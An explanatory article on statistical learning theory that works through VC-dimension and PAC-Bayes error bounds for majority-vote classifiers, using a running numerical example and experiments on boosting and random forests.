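# Error bounds for majority votes: PAC-Bayes bounds compared with VC-dimension bounds

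## Majority votes and what an error bound certifies

A majority vote is a classifier that combines other classifiers, called voters. Each voter has a weight and assigns a label to an input, and the vote outputs the label with the largest total weight. An error bound is an upper limit on how often the vote will be wrong on new examples, computed from the available examples and valid with a stated probability. Most of these bounds come from VC theory or PAC-Bayes theory. VC theory, the older of the two, measures the richness of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. PAC-Bayes theory, which dates from the late 1990s, measures how far the weights learned from the data are from a distribution chosen in advance. The two theories can give very different bounds for the same vote on the same data.

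N voters h₁, …, h_N have non-negative weights w₁, …, w_N that sum to 1. On an input x, the vote picks the label y for which the voters with h_i(x) = y have the largest total weight. The cautious convention is to count a tie as a mistake. Many machine learning methods fit this description. Besides the obvious cases of random forests and boosting, Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, include support vector machines and even the last layer of a neural network.

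A majority vote can be more accurate or less accurate than its individual voters, depending on how their mistakes overlap. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs and three voters, each wrong on only one input, a different one for each voter. Each voter has an error rate of one third, but two of the three are right on every input, so the vote is never wrong. If three voters each err 20% of the time, independently of one another, the vote errs 10.4% of the time. If they still err 20% of the time each, but exactly two are wrong whenever any of them is, the vote errs 30% of the time. Germain and colleagues point out that a vote can be perfect even when its voters are barely better than a coin flip. This happens when slightly less than half the voting weight is on the wrong label for every example.

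A random forest is an equal-weight vote of decision trees. In the version Breiman tested in *Random Forests* (2001), each tree grows on its own training set, drawn with replacement from the original examples, and can split only on a few randomly chosen input variables at each branching point. Both kinds of randomness make the trees err on different examples. On a satellite-image dataset with six classes, the individual trees misclassified 17.2% of examples, while a vote of 100 trees misclassified 8.6%. On a letter-recognition dataset, the error rate fell from 19.8% to 3.5%.

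Boosting produces its voters one after another. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, keeps a weight on every training example. In each round it obtains a simple rule that does a little better than guessing on the weighted examples, then shifts weight towards the examples that this rule got wrong. The rules then vote, with more accurate rules counting for more. For two labels, Freund and Schapire proved that if the rule of round t has weighted error ½ − γ_t, the vote is wrong on at most a share exp(−2 Σ γ_t²) of the training examples. If every rule has a weighted error of 40% (γ_t = 0.1), 461 rounds bring this limit below 1 in 10,000, so the vote makes no mistakes on a training set of 10,000 examples. This result covers only the training examples, and error bounds address how often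 the vote is wrong on new ones.

### True error, training error, confidence

The true error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a new example. We can't observe it because we don't know the distribution that the examples come from. The training error is the fraction of the m examples used in the bound that the classifier mislabels. The name is slightly misleading, because it also applies when the classifier wasn't trained on those examples, and most people would then call it the test error.

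The link between the two depends on the assumption that the m examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that future examples come from the same distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, stresses that independence is the only unverifiable assumption in this setting, and that everything else depends on it. In his example of forecasting rain, consecutive days are clearly not independent, but well-separated days roughly are. Neither theory has a bound that covers future examples from a different distribution, as when a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* is applied to tweets, an example from Seldin's (2025) textbook *Machine Learning*.

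Even a properly drawn random sample can be unrepresentative, just as a fair coin can, very rarely, land heads a thousand times in a row. Every bound therefore comes with a number δ, the maximum probability of drawing a sample for which the bound falls below the true error. At confidence 1 − δ = 95%, the method for computing the bound fails for at most 5% of possible samples. The randomness is all in the sample, and the true error is a fixed number.

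An error bound is non-vacuous if it is below 1, but it can still be of no practical use. With two equally common labels, a coin toss has an error of 0.50, so a bound of 0.70 doesn't guarantee that a classifier does better than guessing.

### The bound for a classifier fixed in advance

Suppose someone fixes a classifier (a single tree, or a whole vote with its weights) before looking at the m examples. If its true error is p, each example is a coin toss that comes up "mistake" with probability p, and the number of mistakes X has a binomial distribution. The danger is a lucky sample, one on which the share of mistakes is at most some q well below p. For any λ > 0,

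P(X ≤ qm) = P(e^(−λX) ≥ e^(−λqm)) ≤ e^(λqm) · (p·e^(−λ) + 1 − p)^m.

The last step is Markov's inequality, which limits the chance that a non-negative quantity is large by its average, and independence turns that average into an m-th power. The right-hand side is smallest when e^λ = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)). Putting this value in gives the result that Langford uses:

P(X ≤ qm) ≤ e^(−m · kl(q‖p)), with kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

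kl(q‖p) is the binary relative entropy, which is zero when q = p and grows as q and p move apart. For example, kl(0.10‖0.12) is about 0.002, but with 10,000 examples the exponent is −19.9. A classifier with true error 0.12 therefore has at most about a 2 in a billion chance of making 1,000 or fewer mistakes.

The bound comes from reading this backwards. For a given true error p there is a threshold below p at which the relative entropy reaches exactly ln(1/δ)/m, and the training error falls to that threshold or lower with probability at most δ. Outside that event, every true error too far above the observed training error is ruled out. The largest one left is the inverse kl,

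kl⁻¹(q, ε) = the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ ε,

and the hold-out bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ kl⁻¹(training error, ln(1/δ)/m).

kl⁻¹ has no closed formula, but kl(q‖p) increases with p above q, so a binary search between q and 1 finds it. Twenty halvings give six decimal places. The code has to set the term 0·ln 0 to zero explicitly.

All the comparisons from here on use the same numerical example, with m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The voters have an average error of 0.20 on these examples, and their vote has a training error of 0.10, or 1,000 mistakes. Voting reduces the error by about the same proportion on Breiman's satellite images, so these numbers are not unusual. N is left unspecified because the comparisons examine its effect. If someone had fixed the vote beforehand, then ln(20)/10,000 = 0.0003 and the inverse kl gives 0.1075, so an observed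 error of 10% certifies a true error of at most 10.75%.

Other versions of the bound trade accuracy for convenience. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.105. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of generalization in AI research agents, uses the kl version and describes it as a relaxation of this exact calculation, known in statistics as the Clopper–Pearson interval. In the other direction, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)² leads to the familiar formula

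true error ≤ training error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),

which gives 0.112 here. The difference looks small, and at an error of 10% it is. With no mistakes in 10,000 examples the square-root formula still gives 0.012, while the inverse kl gives 0.0003, forty times less. The kl version loses a little to the exact one for a single classifier. It is the one to keep, though, since it extends to averages over many voters.

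Adding two standard deviations to the observed error is not a sound way to bound the true error. Langford calls this practice a relic of the times when computer time was expensive. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the test set, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the method gives an upper bound of zero on the true error, however small the test set.

### Choosing with the same data

All of this requires a classifier that does not depend on the m examples. Random forests and boosting violate this condition most directly, because they build the classifier from those examples. Choosing the best of several finished classifiers by their scores on the examples also violates it.

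Suppose 1,000 classifiers each have a true error of exactly 0.10 and err independently. On 10,000 examples, most will have a measured error close to 0.10, but the luckiest will have one of about 0.090. The hold-out bound then puts that classifier's true error at no more than 0.098, which is false. The bound fails for any given classifier in fewer than 1 sample in 100, but among 1,000 classifiers it almost certainly fails for at least one, and choosing the lowest measured error selects a classifier for which it failed.

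Seldin gives an extreme version. A university has 2n students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers is a candidate, then after seeing n students one can always find a candidate with zero training error, so the training error gives no information about the true error. The chosen candidate can do no better than guess for the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total, so its true error is at least one quarter.

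Fresh examples restore the hold-out bound, but they can't be used for training, which Langford regards as a serious drawback when data are scarce. They also stay fresh for only one use. In another of Seldin's cases, someone tests a nearest-neighbour classifier on the test set, dislikes the result, trains a neural network and keeps it because it scores better on the same set. The test set has then been used to choose the classifier, so it is no longer fresh and the hold-out bound no longer applies.

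For a finite list of K candidates, fixed in advance, there is a repair that needs no extra data. Compute the hold-out bound for each candidate with δ/K in place of δ. Each of the K bounds fails with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum, δ. This is the union bound. With probability 1 − δ all K limits hold at once, and then it does not matter how anyone chose among the candidates:

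true error ≤ kl⁻¹(training error, ln(K/δ)/m).

For the lucky classifier above this gives 0.104, which is correct again. The price of the choice is ln K, and a logarithm grows slowly. It is less comforting when the candidates are votes. Suppose that the N voters themselves were fixed beforehand and that the data serve only to decide which of them get a seat in an equal-weight vote. There are 2^N subsets, so ln K is about 0.69·N. With the training error held at 0.10, the running example gives:

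| Candidates K | What they might be | Bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a vote fixed beforehand | 0.1075 |
| 1,000 | a list of finished votes | 0.114 |
| 1,000,000 | a longer list | 0.118 |
| 2^100 | all subsets of 100 voters | 0.140 |
| 2^1,000 | all subsets of 1,000 voters | 0.246 |
| 2^10,000 | all subsets of 10,000 voters | 0.662 |

The last entry is higher than the error rate of a coin toss on two balanced classes. It is still below 1 because the inverse kl never reaches 1 unless the training error does. The square-root formula can exceed 1, and does so at roughly 23,000 voters.

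The K candidates can have unequal shares of δ, as long as the shares add up to at most 1 and are fixed before anyone sees the data. If candidate h gets a share π(h), the term ln K in its bound becomes ln(1/π(h)). Suppose the equal-weight vote of all N voters gets half of δ, and the other half is split evenly among the remaining subsets. If the full vote has training error 0.10, its bound is 0.108, whether N is 100 or 10,000. For each of the other subsets, the term is ln 2 larger than before. The term for the chosen candidate can therefore depend on how well one guessed the choice before seeing the data, rather than on the number of candidates.

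A cleverer proof cannot, in general, reduce these penalties. Langford constructed learning problems in which the bound with unequal shares, in its exact binomial form, fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is nearly all of the allowed δ. His candidates make their mistakes independently given the label, so each one is another chance for a misleadingly low training error. He also notes that if all the candidates are the same classifier, the hold-out bound is the right one and the factor K is unnecessary. Majority votes are often much closer to this second case. Two votes over 1,000 voters that differ in only one voter give the same label on nearly every input, but the union bound adds a penalty for each as if they were unrelated.

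The count also fails for real weights, because even two voters can be weighted in infinitely many ways, which makes ln K infinite. In practice, the voters are also learned from the data. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) still treats the certification of a single weighted vote as an active research problem. How much does choosing both the voters and their weights from the data add to the error bound, and how does that amount grow with N?

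## Computing a VC-dimension bound for a vote

There are infinitely many ways to divide the weight between two voters, but the voter with more than half of it decides every label, so ties aside, these weightings give only two classifiers. With more voters, infinitely many weightings still produce only finitely many patterns of labels, called labellings, on a finite set of points. VC theory uses the number of labellings in the union bound in place of the number of classifiers. The form given here covers problems with two labels, −1 and +1.

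A class of classifiers shatters a set of n points if it produces all 2^n labellings of them. The growth function G(n) is the largest number of labellings that the class produces on any n points, and the VC dimension D is the largest n for which G(n) = 2^n. A decision stump, for example, compares one input variable with a cutoff and gives one label above it and the other below. With one input variable, stumps produce 2n labellings of n different points. They produce all four labellings of two points, but only six of the eight labellings of three points, because no stump gives the outer points one label and the middle point the other. Stumps on one variable therefore have VC dimension 2.

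Sauer's lemma limits the growth function beyond the VC dimension. For n ≥ D,

G(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,D) ≤ (en/D)^D,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. Up to n = D the number of labellings can double with every new point, and after that it grows only like a power of n. The difference is enormous. There are about 10^6,020 conceivable labellings of 20,000 points, and a class with VC dimension 100 produces fewer than 10^274 of them.

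### The bound and its constants

The classical VC bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( [D(ln(2m/D) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m ).

The term D(ln(2m/D) + 1) is the logarithm of Sauer's limit for 2m points. There are 2m points because the proof adds a hypothetical second sample of m examples to the training sample. If a classifier's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε, then with probability at least one half, its error on the second sample exceeds its training error by almost as much. Only the labels a classifier gives to the 2m pooled points matter, so there are at most G(2m) cases. In each case, a random division of the pool into two halves puts that many more mistakes into the second half with probability at most about exp(−mε²). A union bound over the labellings then gives the formula, apart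 from an extra 1/m, which is 0.0001 in the running example.

Other versions have larger constants. Freund and Schapire quote a theorem from Vapnik's book with a factor of 2 in front of the root and ln(9/δ) inside it. The lecture notes *A second look at the theory of generalization* give a more conservative form:

true error ≤ training error + √( (8/m) · [ln G(2m) + ln(4/δ)] ).

The 8 comes from a simpler proof, which only requires a gap of ε/2 between the two samples and uses a cruder estimate for the random division. The smaller gap adds a factor of 4 and the cruder estimate a factor of 2. For m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and D = 100, the penalty (the amount added to the training error) is 0.25 in the classical form, 0.50 in the form that Freund and Schapire quote and 0.71 in the form with the 8. The calculations below use the classical form, which is the most favourable to VC theory.

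As with any union bound, the guarantee holds for whichever candidate is chosen, but the class has to contain every vote that the learning procedure could have produced from some sample, not just the one it did produce. People often get D wrong here, because it depends on whether the data determined only the weights or also the voters.

### Fixed voters, learned weights

Suppose the choice of the N voters does not depend on the m examples, which serve only to set the weights. The voters might be stumps with cutoffs on a preset grid, or trees trained on other data. Each input x becomes a list of N votes, v(x) = (h₁(x), …, h_N(x)), and the majority vote outputs +1 when the weighted sum w·v(x) is positive. The boundary w·v = 0 is a plane through the origin in N dimensions, so the majority vote outputs +1 when v(x) lies in the half-space on the positive side of that plane.

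Half-spaces of this kind can't shatter N + 1 points. Any N + 1 vectors in N dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers c_i, not all zero, with Σ c_i v(x_i) = 0. No vote can label the points +1 wherever c_i is positive and −1 wherever it is negative, because every non-zero term of Σ c_i (w·v(x_i)) would then be positive, but the sum is zero. So D is at most N, or N + 1 if the learner can also move the threshold away from zero.

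In the running example, 100 voters give a penalty of 0.25 and a bound of 0.35 on the true error. With 1,000 voters, the penalty is 0.63 and the bound is 0.73, which is worse than the 0.50 error rate of a coin toss on two balanced classes. The bound passes 0.50 at a little over 300 voters and reaches 1 at about 2,700. The penalty shrinks slowly with more data, so reducing it to 0.05 for 1,000 voters would take about 4 million examples.

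The number of voters N can overstate the VC-dimension D. If negative weights are allowed, D is exactly the number of linearly independent voters, so duplicate voters don't increase it. But two voters that disagree only on a single rare input usually still count as two dimensions.

This calculation does not apply to a random forest grown on the m examples, even though the forest's weights are not learned, because the trees themselves were built from the data. Entering N = 100 for a forest of 100 trees gives 0.25, which looks plausible, but no theorem supports it.

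### Learned voters

When the data also determine the voters, the class contains all votes of T voters from some larger class, such as all stumps or all trees up to a given size. Let d be the VC dimension of that larger class. Freund and Schapire proved that for d ≥ 2 the VC dimension of the votes satisfies

D ≤ 2(d + 1)(T + 1) · log₂(e(T + 1)).

The proof counts labellings. Take any n points. By Sauer's lemma, a single voter can label them in at most (en/d)^d ways, so there are at most (en/d)^(dT) ways to choose the labels of all T voters. Once these are settled, the points are vectors in T dimensions and the vote is a half-space with an adjustable threshold. Half-spaces of this kind have VC dimension T + 1, so the weights contribute at most (en/(T + 1))^(T+1) further possibilities. Altogether,

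number of labellings ≤ (en/d)^(dT) · (en/(T + 1))^(T+1).

Freund and Schapire use a slightly larger but simpler limit, (en/(d + 1))^((d+1)(T+1)), from a theorem by Baum and Haussler on networks of classifiers. Let L = log₂(e(T + 1)) and n = 2(d + 1)(T + 1)L. The base-2 logarithm of the limit is then (d + 1)(T + 1)(L + 1 + log₂ L). This is smaller than n because 1 + log₂ L < L whenever L > 2, and L is above 2 even for T = 1. The votes therefore produce fewer than the 2^n labellings needed to shatter n points.

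One-variable stumps have VC dimension d = 2, so ten voters give D ≤ 323 and a penalty of 0.41. With a training error of 0.10, the bound is 0.51, which does not guarantee that a vote of ten stumps trained on 10,000 examples beats a coin toss. At the same training error, the bound passes 1 at 60 voters. A hundred voters give D ≤ 4,909 and a penalty of 1.09.

Part of this is avoidable. The standard calculation converts a count of labellings into a dimension, and Sauer's lemma then converts the dimension back into a much larger count. For ten stumps and 2m = 20,000 points, the product above gives an upper bound of 298 on the natural logarithm of the number of labellings, while going through D = 323 gives 1,656. The proof of the VC bound uses only ln G(2m), so the bound can be computed directly from the product.

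| Number of voters | Penalty: fixed voters, learned weights | Penalty: learned voters with d = 2, by way of D | Penalty: learned voters with d = 2, labellings counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | above 1 | above 1 |

Direct counting raises the number of voters at which the bound reaches 1 from 60 to 317. This improvement has no drawback, but the bound is still vacuous for votes with 317 or more voters.

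It is also of little use for decision trees, where d is much larger than 2. A tree that cuts one numerical variable into 1,000 intervals, one for each leaf, can assign any combination of labels to 1,000 points in different intervals. The class of trees with 1,000 leaves therefore has a VC dimension of at least 1,000, and a single tree from it has a penalty of at least 0.63 in the running example, even without voting.

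### Lower bounds on the VC dimension of votes

For votes of stumps on one variable, D itself grows linearly with T, so the growth in Freund and Schapire's upper limit on D is not just the result of a loose proof. Along the line, a vote of T stumps changes its label at most T times, so it can't give alternating labels to T + 2 points. With an adjustable threshold, it can produce every pattern that has T changes or fewer, which covers all labellings of T + 1 points. The true VC dimension is therefore T + 1, which is 11 for ten stumps and 101 for a hundred. The formula's values of 323 and 4,909 are far too high. Using the true value reduces the penalty for a hundred stumps from 1.09 to 0.25.

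For richer classes, even the logarithmic factor is necessary. The evidence comes from work on unions of sets, where a point belongs to the union if at least one of k classifiers accepts it. Adding k − 1 voters that accept everything turns a majority vote into a union, because one more acceptance then gives a majority of the 2k − 1 votes. Lower bounds for unions therefore also apply to majority votes with about twice as many voters, provided that the class contains a classifier that accepts everything.

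In 1989, Blumer and colleagues showed that k-fold unions of sets from a class of VC dimension d have VC dimension at most of order d·k·log k, and that some classes reach order d·k. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018) trace the history of the gap between these bounds in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension*. Eisenstat and Angluin closed it in 2007 for d ≥ 5 by randomly constructing an abstract class that needs the log k factor. In 2009, Eisenstat found a class with d at most 2 that also needs it. For d = 1, the VC dimension of the unions is at most k.

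Csikós and her co-authors showed that even ordinary classifiers, half-spaces in four or more dimensions, behave as badly as such constructions. Their proof starts from a known family of boxes. For any selection of boxes from this family, at most k points suffice to hit every box outside the selection while missing every box in it. They turn each box into a point and each hitting point into a half-space, so that unions of k half-spaces can pick out any subset of the new points. The number of new points is of order d·k·log k. They also mention that several papers in learning theory had wrongly assumed a limit of order d·k.

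*Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) describes as largely resolved the question of how the VC dimension grows under such combinations. A sharper general theorem could improve the constants in Freund and Schapire's formula, but not the d·T·log T order of growth.

Restricting the votes can remove the dependence on the number of voters. *Boosting Simple Learners* (Alon, Gonen and colleagues, 2021) bounds the number of points that votes can shatter if they must get every point right by a margin of at least γ, meaning that the weight behind the correct label exceeds the weight behind the wrong one by at least γ. That number is at most of order (d/γ²)·log(d/γ), however many voters take part. Plain VC theory doesn't use this restriction, because the class of all votes includes those that win by very small margins.

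### The worst vote and the worst distribution

The VC bound holds for all votes in the class at once and for every distribution of examples. Its penalty depends only on T, d, m and δ, not on the outcome of training. A vote in which one voter has 99% of the weight and 999 others share the rest therefore has the same penalty as an equal-weight vote of 1,000 voters, although it always makes the same prediction as its dominant voter.

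Any bound that covers all votes and all distributions must include some penalty. Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, that the votes can label them in every possible way, and that each example's correct label is a separate coin toss. Every vote then has a true error of 0.50. In 10,000 examples each input appears about ten times, and by chance one label usually outnumbers the other, say six to four. A vote that gives each input its more frequent label has a training error of about 0.38, so the bound must add at least 0.12 when D is 1,000. The classical formula adds 0.63, about five times as much, so its proof is also loose. But even a perfect proof would leave a penalty that grows with the square root of D, because the bound must also hold when the labels are pure noise.

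A theorem about one specific learning rule can do better, at least in theory. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) concerns a vote of three classifiers, each making no mistakes on its own third of n examples. If the correct labels come from a classifier in the same class, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the vote is at most 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n. No learning rule can improve on this rate, apart from the constant. But with d = 2 and δ = 0.05, the bound only drops below 1 at about 50 million examples. Results of this kind describe how fast errors shrink as data accumulate and are not meant to certify a particular classifier.

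### Boosted trees on the letter dataset

Because the penalty grows with T, it is tempting to read the VC bound as a forecast: once the training error has stopped falling, more voters should make the vote worse on new examples. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, tested this on the letter-recognition data with C4.5, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. A single C4.5 tree had a test error of 13.8%. AdaBoost then combined up to 1,000 trees:

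| Boosting rounds | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.1% |

After 1,000 rounds, the vote contained more than two million tree nodes. It had made no training mistakes since round 5, yet adding the next 995 trees cut its test error by nearly two thirds. Bagging, which resamples the data for each tree as a random forest does, did not get worse either, and its test error with 1,000 trees was 6.6%.

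The experiment does not refute the theorem, because an upper limit above 100% is compatible with any test error, including one that keeps falling. The two-label formula also doesn't apply directly to a problem with 26 letters. But the bound failed to explain when votes overfit, and Schapire and his co-authors call its prediction clearly incorrect for these experiments. Two of them, Freund and Schapire, had made that prediction themselves in their 1997 paper, where they proposed using the VC bound to decide how many rounds to run. On the letter data, that rule would have stopped at round 5 at the latest, since from then on the training error stays at zero and only the penalty changes. The resulting vote would have made almost three times as many mistakes as the one with 1,000 trees.

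The same pattern appeared on other datasets. Drucker and Cortes had noticed it earlier, and Quinlan and Breiman also reported it. A decade later, Mease and Wyner (2008) still listed boosting's apparent resistance to overfitting, seen in many simulated and real datasets, among the main unanswered questions about AdaBoost. Schapire and his colleagues explained it by arguing that extra rounds keep enlarging the margins on the training examples after the training error reaches zero.

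AdaBoost does not always resist overfitting. When it combined stumps instead of trees on a heart-disease dataset, the test error rose with the number of rounds, as the VC bound would suggest. This supports the theory only in part, because stumps have a far smaller VC dimension than C4.5 trees, so for equal T and m the bound on the error is much higher for the trees. The two experiments also differ in sample size and probably in label noise, so they can't show which difference explains the results. They do show that the number of voters and the richness of their class are a poor guide to whether a particular vote has overfitted.

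## Computing the basic PAC-Bayes bound for a vote

A VC bound adds the same penalty to every vote in a class, whatever weights training produced. The penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on those weights and is small if they are close to weights chosen before seeing the examples. The basic version first bounds the average error of the voters, which is much easier to control than the error of the vote. A one-line argument then turns this into a bound on the vote's error.

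### Prior, posterior and Gibbs classifier

Voting weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the voters. PAC-Bayes theory compares two such distributions. The prior P must not depend on the m examples in the bound. The posterior Q may depend on them in any way, and for a majority vote it is simply the list of weights w₁, …, w_N. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

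KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

The KL divergence is zero when Q and P are equal, and infinite if Q gives weight to a voter that has probability zero under P. With only two voters, it is the binary relative entropy kl from the hold-out bound. Suppose the prior P gives 1,000 voters equal probability, and training puts half the weight on ten of them, in equal shares, and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 990. The KL divergence is then 0.5·ln 50 + 0.5·ln 0.505, or about 1.6.

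The names "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where a prior expresses what someone believes and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior. The PAC-Bayes bound doesn't require the prior to express a belief or the posterior to come from Bayes' rule. Seldin calls the prior an auxiliary construction for deriving the bound, and nobody has to assume that it describes anything real. A bad prior raises the bound but doesn't invalidate it. If 90% of the prior probability sits on voters that turn out to be useless, and the posterior moves all of it to the others without changing their proportions, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. The bound divides this number by m, so with 10,000 examples the bad prior raises the bound very little. Choosing the prior after looking at the m examples would invalidate the bound, though a prior may be learned from other data, as a later section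 explains.

The average error of the voters is also the error of the Gibbs classifier, which draws one voter from the posterior for each prediction and outputs that voter's label. It can therefore label the same input differently on two occasions. Its true error is Σ w_i × (true error of h_i), and its training error is the same weighted average of the training errors, which is 0.20 in the running example. Nobody has to use this classifier to make predictions. The theory includes it because, unlike the vote's error, its error is a weighted average of the voters' errors.

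### The bound and its proof

The theorem assumes that the voters, like the prior, do not depend on the m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q then satisfies

Gibbs true error ≤ kl⁻¹(Gibbs training error, [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m).

Seeger and Langford proved the first version of the bound in the early 2000s, and Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reduced the logarithmic term to its present size. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) treats the bound as central to the theory because many other PAC-Bayes bounds follow from it. Bastian and colleagues still used this form in 2026.

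The proof starts with a single voter whose true error is p. Its number of mistakes X has a binomial distribution, as in the hold-out bound. Consider the average of e^(m·kl(X/m‖p)) over all possible samples. This exponential is huge for samples on which the training error is far from p, but such samples are also extremely rare, and the two effects nearly cancel. For X = k, the probability times the exponential is

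C(m,k) p^k (1 − p)^(m−k) · (k/(mp))^k · ((m − k)/(m(1 − p)))^(m−k) = C(m,k) (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k).

The true error p has dropped out. What remains is the probability that a coin with bias k/m lands heads exactly k times in m tosses, which for most k is of order 1/√m. Adding this up over k = 0, …, m gives a number of order √m. Maurer proved that the sum is at most 2√m for m ≥ 8, and Germain and colleagues point out that a computer can check the smaller values. So for every voter h,

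average over samples of e^(m·kl(training error of h‖true error of h)) ≤ 2√m.

Next, average this exponential over the prior. Call the result A:

A = Σ P(h) e^(m·kl(training error of h‖true error of h)).

A depends on the sample, and its average over samples is also at most 2√m because we can average over voters and samples in either order. This is the only step of the proof that uses the choice of prior. It fails if P depends on the sample, but it does not require P to favour good voters.

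A is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound on a single number is the only probabilistic step in the theorem.

The last part moves from the prior to the posterior and involves no probability over samples. For any function f of the voters and any posterior Q,

Σ Q(h) f(h) − KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln(P(h) e^(f(h))/Q(h)) ≤ ln Σ P(h) e^(f(h)).

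The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. This is the change of measure. With f(h) = m·kl(training error of h‖true error of h), the right-hand side is ln A. So whenever A is at most 2√m/δ, every posterior satisfies

Σ Q(h) · m · kl(training error of h‖true error of h) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).

Finally, because kl is convex, the relative entropy between the two average errors is at most the average of the relative entropies. Dividing by m and applying the inverse kl gives the theorem.

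The union bound allows for a separate failure for each candidate, so it depends on the number of candidates. The PAC-Bayes bound can fail only if A is too large; otherwise, it holds for all posteriors at once. One can therefore choose the weights after seeing the examples, by any procedure, even from infinitely many weightings.

In the running example, 2√m/δ is 200/0.05 = 4,000, and its logarithm is 8.29. If the prior and posterior both give all voters the same weight, the KL divergence is zero and the second argument of the inverse kl is 8.29/m = 0.00083. The binary search used for the hold-out bound then gives a Gibbs true error of at most 0.2166.

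Two closed formulas are useful for checking such a result. Let q be the Gibbs training error and ε the second argument of the inverse kl. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) uses the upper bound q + √(ε/2) on the inverse kl, which gives 0.2204 here. Seldin also derives the bound q + √(2qε) + 2ε, which gives 0.2199. The two differ much more when the voters make few mistakes. At q = 0, Seldin's formula gives 0.0017 and the first formula gives 0.020.

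The term ln(2√m/δ) replaces the ln(1/δ) of the hold-out bound. For one classifier fixed in advance, with a training error of 0.10, the PAC-Bayes theorem gives 0.113 and the hold-out bound gives 0.1075. Older papers have ln((m + 1)/δ) instead, which raises the Gibbs bound in the running example from 0.2166 to 0.2202. Maurer describes his improvement as "not spectacular" but significant in terms of δ. With 10,000 examples, a bound that failed with probability 1 in 100 under the version he started from now fails with probability below 1 in 10,000. He also showed that the average of the exponential is at least √m for any voter that is neither always right nor always wrong, so a sharper estimate of that average could take at most ln 2 off the numerator. He identified Markov's inequality as the loosest step and did not know whether some other proof could remove the √m. Some bounds avoid this term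 but multiply the KL divergence by a constant above 1.

### From the Gibbs classifier to the vote

If the correct label has more than half of the weight, the vote is right. So whenever the vote is wrong, voters with at least half of the weight are wrong, and the Gibbs classifier has at least an even chance of drawing one of them. Its error is therefore at least half the error of the vote:

true error of the vote ≤ 2 × Gibbs true error.

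Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002) call this a folk theorem in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* and prove it in one sentence. It holds for any number of labels, whereas the VC formulas in the previous section require exactly two. It also holds when ties count as mistakes.

In the running example, the vote's true error is at most 2 × 0.2166 = 0.433. The calculation needs the Gibbs training error, the KL divergence, m and δ. Germain and colleagues give a worked example that can be used to test code. With a Gibbs training error of 0.30, a KL divergence of 5, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, they find that the true error is at most 0.373 for the Gibbs classifier and 0.746 for the vote. They use the exact sum from the proof in place of 2√m. A program that uses 2√m should return 0.748 for the vote. Solving the same equation for a value below 0.30 gives a lower limit of 0.233 on the Gibbs classifier's true error, but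 this limit does not apply to the vote, which can be far more accurate than its voters.

How much does the factor of two lose? Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give an exact relation. Let a be the average share of the weight on wrong labels over the inputs where the vote is right, and b the same average over the inputs where it is wrong. Then

error of the vote = (Gibbs error − a)/(b − a).

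By definition b is at least ½ and a is at least 0, and substituting these minimum values gives the factor of two. The factor is exact only if the voters are unanimous whenever the vote is right and split exactly in half whenever it is wrong. The running example is far from this case. On the training examples the vote errs 10% of the time and the Gibbs classifier 20%. Since b can't exceed 1, a must be at least 0.11, which means that on average at least 11% of the weight is wrong even where the vote is right. The factor-two bound counts all of that weight as if it could be producing wrong votes.

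### Where the number of voters enters

N does not appear in the theorem. It affects the bound only through the KL divergence, and with a uniform prior, P(h) = 1/N, this is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ w_i ln(N·w_i) = ln N − H(w),

where H(w) = −Σ w_i ln w_i is the entropy of the weights. The entropy is ln N for equal weights and 0 when one voter has all the weight. The KL divergence therefore lies between 0 and ln N. If k of the N voters share the weight equally, it is ln(N/k), so dropping half of the voters costs ln 2 = 0.69, whether N is 100 or a million.

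Throughout the table, the voters' average training error is 0.20 and the vote's training error is 0.10. The voters are fixed in advance, and the data determine only their weights.

| Voters N | PAC-Bayes bound, equal weights | Highest PAC-Bayes bound for any weights | VC bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.433 | 0.442 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.433 | 0.445 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 0.433 | 0.449 | above 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.433 | 0.455 | above 1 |

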